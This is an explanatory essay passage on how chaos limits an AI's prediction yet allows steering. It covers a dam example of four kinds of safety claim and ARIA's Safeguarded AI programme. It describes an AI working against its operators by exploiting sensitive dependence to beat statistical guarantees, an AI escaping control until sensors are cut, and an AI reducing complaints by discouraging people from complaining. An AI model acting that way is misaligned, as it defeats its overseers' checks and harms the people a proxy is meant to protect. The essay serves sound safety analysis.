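In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits even an arbitrarily intelligent system. Good plans depend on predictions, and chaos limits how far ahead any system can predict, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. The essay introduces the investigation that includes Heninger's pinball calculation. They accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, but list two exceptions: systems whose statistics change unpredictably and systems whose statistics depend on how they started.

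AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a story in which an AI's remark slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with tiny factories capable of killing everyone. The paper calls such a plan ridiculous because the chain would at some point depend on something chaotic. It also reports that chaos among neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second. If so, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon diverge from the original, and an AI could not use it to test in detail how that person would respond to a long conversation.

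Chaos makes long, fragile plans less reliable, but an agent can choose a different plan. Pilots cross oceans without predicting every gust, because they can use the plane's controls to correct for gusts as they occur. Swindlers deceive people without simulating their brains. AI Impacts notes that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster, or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. It also doubts that humans aided by narrow AI could match a superintelligence. Many things that people do badly don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems.

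### Steering a chaotic system

An agent can also steer a chaotic system instead of predicting it. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). A chaotic attractor usually contains infinitely many repeating trajectories, all of them unstable. The controller picks one, waits until the system comes close to it, and then makes a small adjustment at each step to keep the system there.

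The doubling rule has a repeating trajectory that alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. Let dₙ be the system's distance from this trajectory, and suppose the controller measures it with an error eₙ of at most δ. Doubling would turn dₙ into 2dₙ, so the controller subtracts twice the measured distance:

$$d_{n+1}=2d_n-2(d_n+e_n)=-2e_n .$$

The old distance cancels, and only the latest measurement error remains. With δ = 0.001, the system stays within 0.002 of the chosen trajectory for as long as the controller keeps measuring, and no adjustment is larger than 0.006. If the controller stops measuring, the distance doubles at each step and passes 0.5 after eight steps. A forecast from a single measurement of the same quality would fail after about nine steps.

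Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tried something similar with Lorenz's three equations in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (2022). One run stood for nature, and the controller made ensemble forecasts using only noisy observations of it. When some ensemble members crossed to the attractor's other wing, the controller gave nature a small push, calculated from the difference between a member that crossed and one that did not. This kept nature on the chosen wing. Longer forecasts allowed smaller pushes, which could be less than 3% of the observation error.

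These results undermine the inference that an unpredictable system must be uncontrollable, but they do not show that anyone could steer a hurricane. Lorenz's system has three variables, and Miyoshi and Sun could push all of them, while the atmosphere has billions, most of which nobody measures. AI Impacts considers the weather partly controllable, for example by seeding clouds, but only with daily adjustments to counter the growing uncertainty.

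Because steering a chaotic system requires constant adjustment, defenders can end an AI's control within about one prediction horizon by cutting off its sensors or its means of acting. This does not help if the AI has already done permanent damage or moved the system into a stable state.

### Four kinds of restricted claim

Suppose an AI operates the gates of a dam above a valley. Engineers could make four kinds of safety claim even though nobody can predict next month's rain.

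| Kind of claim | Example specification | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | For the next six hours, the water stays below the top of the dam | The present water level, a reliable upper limit on inflow for six hours, and a new check before they end |
| All-time bound | The water never rises above the top of the dam | The largest possible inflow, and a proof that the gates can always release more |
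| Statistical | Water released from the dam floods the valley in at most one year in 100 | Long simulations that match past records, and a forecast of how a changing climate will alter the rain |
| Worst case over unmodelled behaviour | For the next six hours, the water stays below the top whatever the operators of another dam upstream do | A limit on what those operators can do, and a proof that covers everything within it |

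For the short-horizon claim, suppose the reservoir covers 10 square kilometres, so that 10 million cubic metres of water raise it by a metre. If at most 600 cubic metres flow in per second and the gates release 200, the reservoir gains at most 8.6 million cubic metres in six hours and rises by at most 0.86 metres. A metre of spare height is therefore enough for those six hours, and the claim requires no forecast beyond them.

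Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited time in this way and switching to a safe mode unless a new check succeeds. The dam cannot simply switch off, just as a self-driving car cannot in traffic, so its safe mode has to keep working. The error formula still applies when the claim is renewed. A year has 1,460 six-hour periods, and a 0.1% chance of a wrong inflow limit in each leaves only 23% confidence that all of the year's limits are right.

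An all-time bound avoids this accumulation and needs no weather forecast, but it holds only if the assumed maximum inflow is correct. Suppose the gates always release 1,000 cubic metres a second when the water comes within half a metre of the top. As long as the inflow stays below 1,000, the water level falls whenever it enters this zone, so a barrier certificate can show that the water never reaches the top. But if a storm brings 1,200 cubic metres a second, the extra 200 fill the last half metre in about seven hours.

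The statistical claim allows for storms of any size if they are rare enough. Records alone can hardly support it, because engineers would need about 300 independent years without a flood to be 95% confident. They have to rely on simulations and assume that the valley's rainfall statistics respond to warming as the model predicts. A better specification might compare the flood risk with the risk if the AI did nothing. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 research plan for a British government-funded programme, gives a limit of this type as an example. Such a limit suits a chaotic system because it compares probabilities instead of individual storms.

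The worst-case claim covers human behaviour, which may be impossible to model both accurately and understandably. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model list a set of possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, and that the verifier check the specification for each one. If the upstream operators can release up to 300 extra cubic metres a second, the water could rise by 1.5 metres in six hours instead of 0.86. The AI then has to keep more of the reservoir empty, which leaves less water for farms and electricity. If the set includes everything people could physically do, such as blowing up the dam, no useful safety claim is possible.

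These claims can support each other. A short-horizon check can allow efficient operation in normal conditions, while an all-time bound covers the safe mode. Monitoring can show whether the inflow has exceeded the assumed limit, much as forecasters watch an ensemble's spread, but it helps only if the alarm leaves enough time to act.

### Harms that restricted claims miss

Restricting a claim to predictable quantities can leave out the harm that matters. A limit of one flood per century for the whole valley would let the AI send every flood to the same village. Engineers could set a limit for each village, but smaller groups have fewer past floods from which to estimate risk. Nobody can predict which people a storm will harm decades from now, so a specification can at most require that the AI not raise anyone's risk, and even that depends on an accurate estimate of each person's risk.

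The rarest events are often the most important, but the evidence about them is the weakest. A claim about a once-in-10,000-years flood relies almost entirely on a model, because no river has a long enough record to test it.

Statistical claims also fail against an agent that exploits sensitive dependence, because they normally rely on the agent's small disturbances being independent of the fine details of the system's state. A typical Lorenz trajectory spends half its time on each wing, but Miyoshi and Sun controlled one so that it stayed on a single wing.

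The doubling rule shows how much such targeting can matter. Shifting each result y by ε sin(2πy) changed the long-run average of cos(2πx) at a rate of −π per unit of ε. An agent that measures y more finely could shift it by ε sin(64πy) instead. No shift is larger than before, but now the n = 5 term in Ruelle's formula is the one that does not vanish:

$$\frac{d\langle\cos 2\pi x\rangle}{d\varepsilon}=-2\pi\cdot 2^5\cdot\tfrac12=-32\pi .$$

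Small pushes of the same maximum size now have 32 times the effect, and a pattern twice as fine would double the effect again. Measuring how a system responds to ordinary disturbances therefore does not show what a well-informed agent could do with equally small pushes.

All-time bounds are much more robust to deliberate pushes, because they already cover every pattern of pushes up to a given size. In the Lorenz system, moderate pushes only slightly enlarged the ball in which the state is guaranteed to stay, however an agent chose them. If an AI might be working against its operators, the verifier should treat the AI's outputs as worst-case disturbances rather than as noise.

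Some harms have no large-scale measure. A stolen password doesn't change any average that engineers normally monitor. Bad medical advice may affect only one person, and whether it is harmful depends on facts about that person. Developers can choose a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute can stop tracking harm once an AI optimises for it. For example, an AI could reduce complaints by discouraging people from complaining.

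### Critics and the British programme

Andrew Dickson doubts that world models can support strong guarantees outside computing. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete sets of symbolic rules that formal proofs require, and that even with complete rules, measuring the starting state accurately enough would be very hard. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes a similar case about biology. The speaker says that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown and that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

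These objections are strong against a promise that an AI will never design a harmful molecule, but weaker against the claim about the dam, which requires a limit on inflow, not a complete theory of rain. However, many of the worst fears about AI concern biology and human behaviour, where such limits are hard to find.

One large test of the approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

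The programme has since changed its plans. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple, then its director, stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because he expected that ordinary frontier models would soon gain many of the necessary skills. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that it moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, and has made cybersecurity the first application.

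According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled a planned second round of funding for systems that combine software with physical processes. It had hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but concluded that rapid progress had proved this wrong. Dalrymple, now a technical adviser, has also lowered his expectations; Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him as saying that the science needed to assume AI systems are reliable is unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He sees controlling and limiting the damage as the next best option.

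ARIA does not give chaos as a reason for the change, but software avoids most of the problems chaos causes. A digital circuit pushes each voltage back towards 0 or 1, so small disturbances die out, and a program's rules are exact. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Physics can still matter, because attackers have broken into some verified systems through the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues note.

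In September 2026, ARIA was still offering funding for cybersecurity on its *Funded projects* page. Several theory projects had closed, but others continued, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents in the world. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann lists climate and weather modelling as a later goal, and suggests that verification there may have to show that a model is consistent rather than correct.
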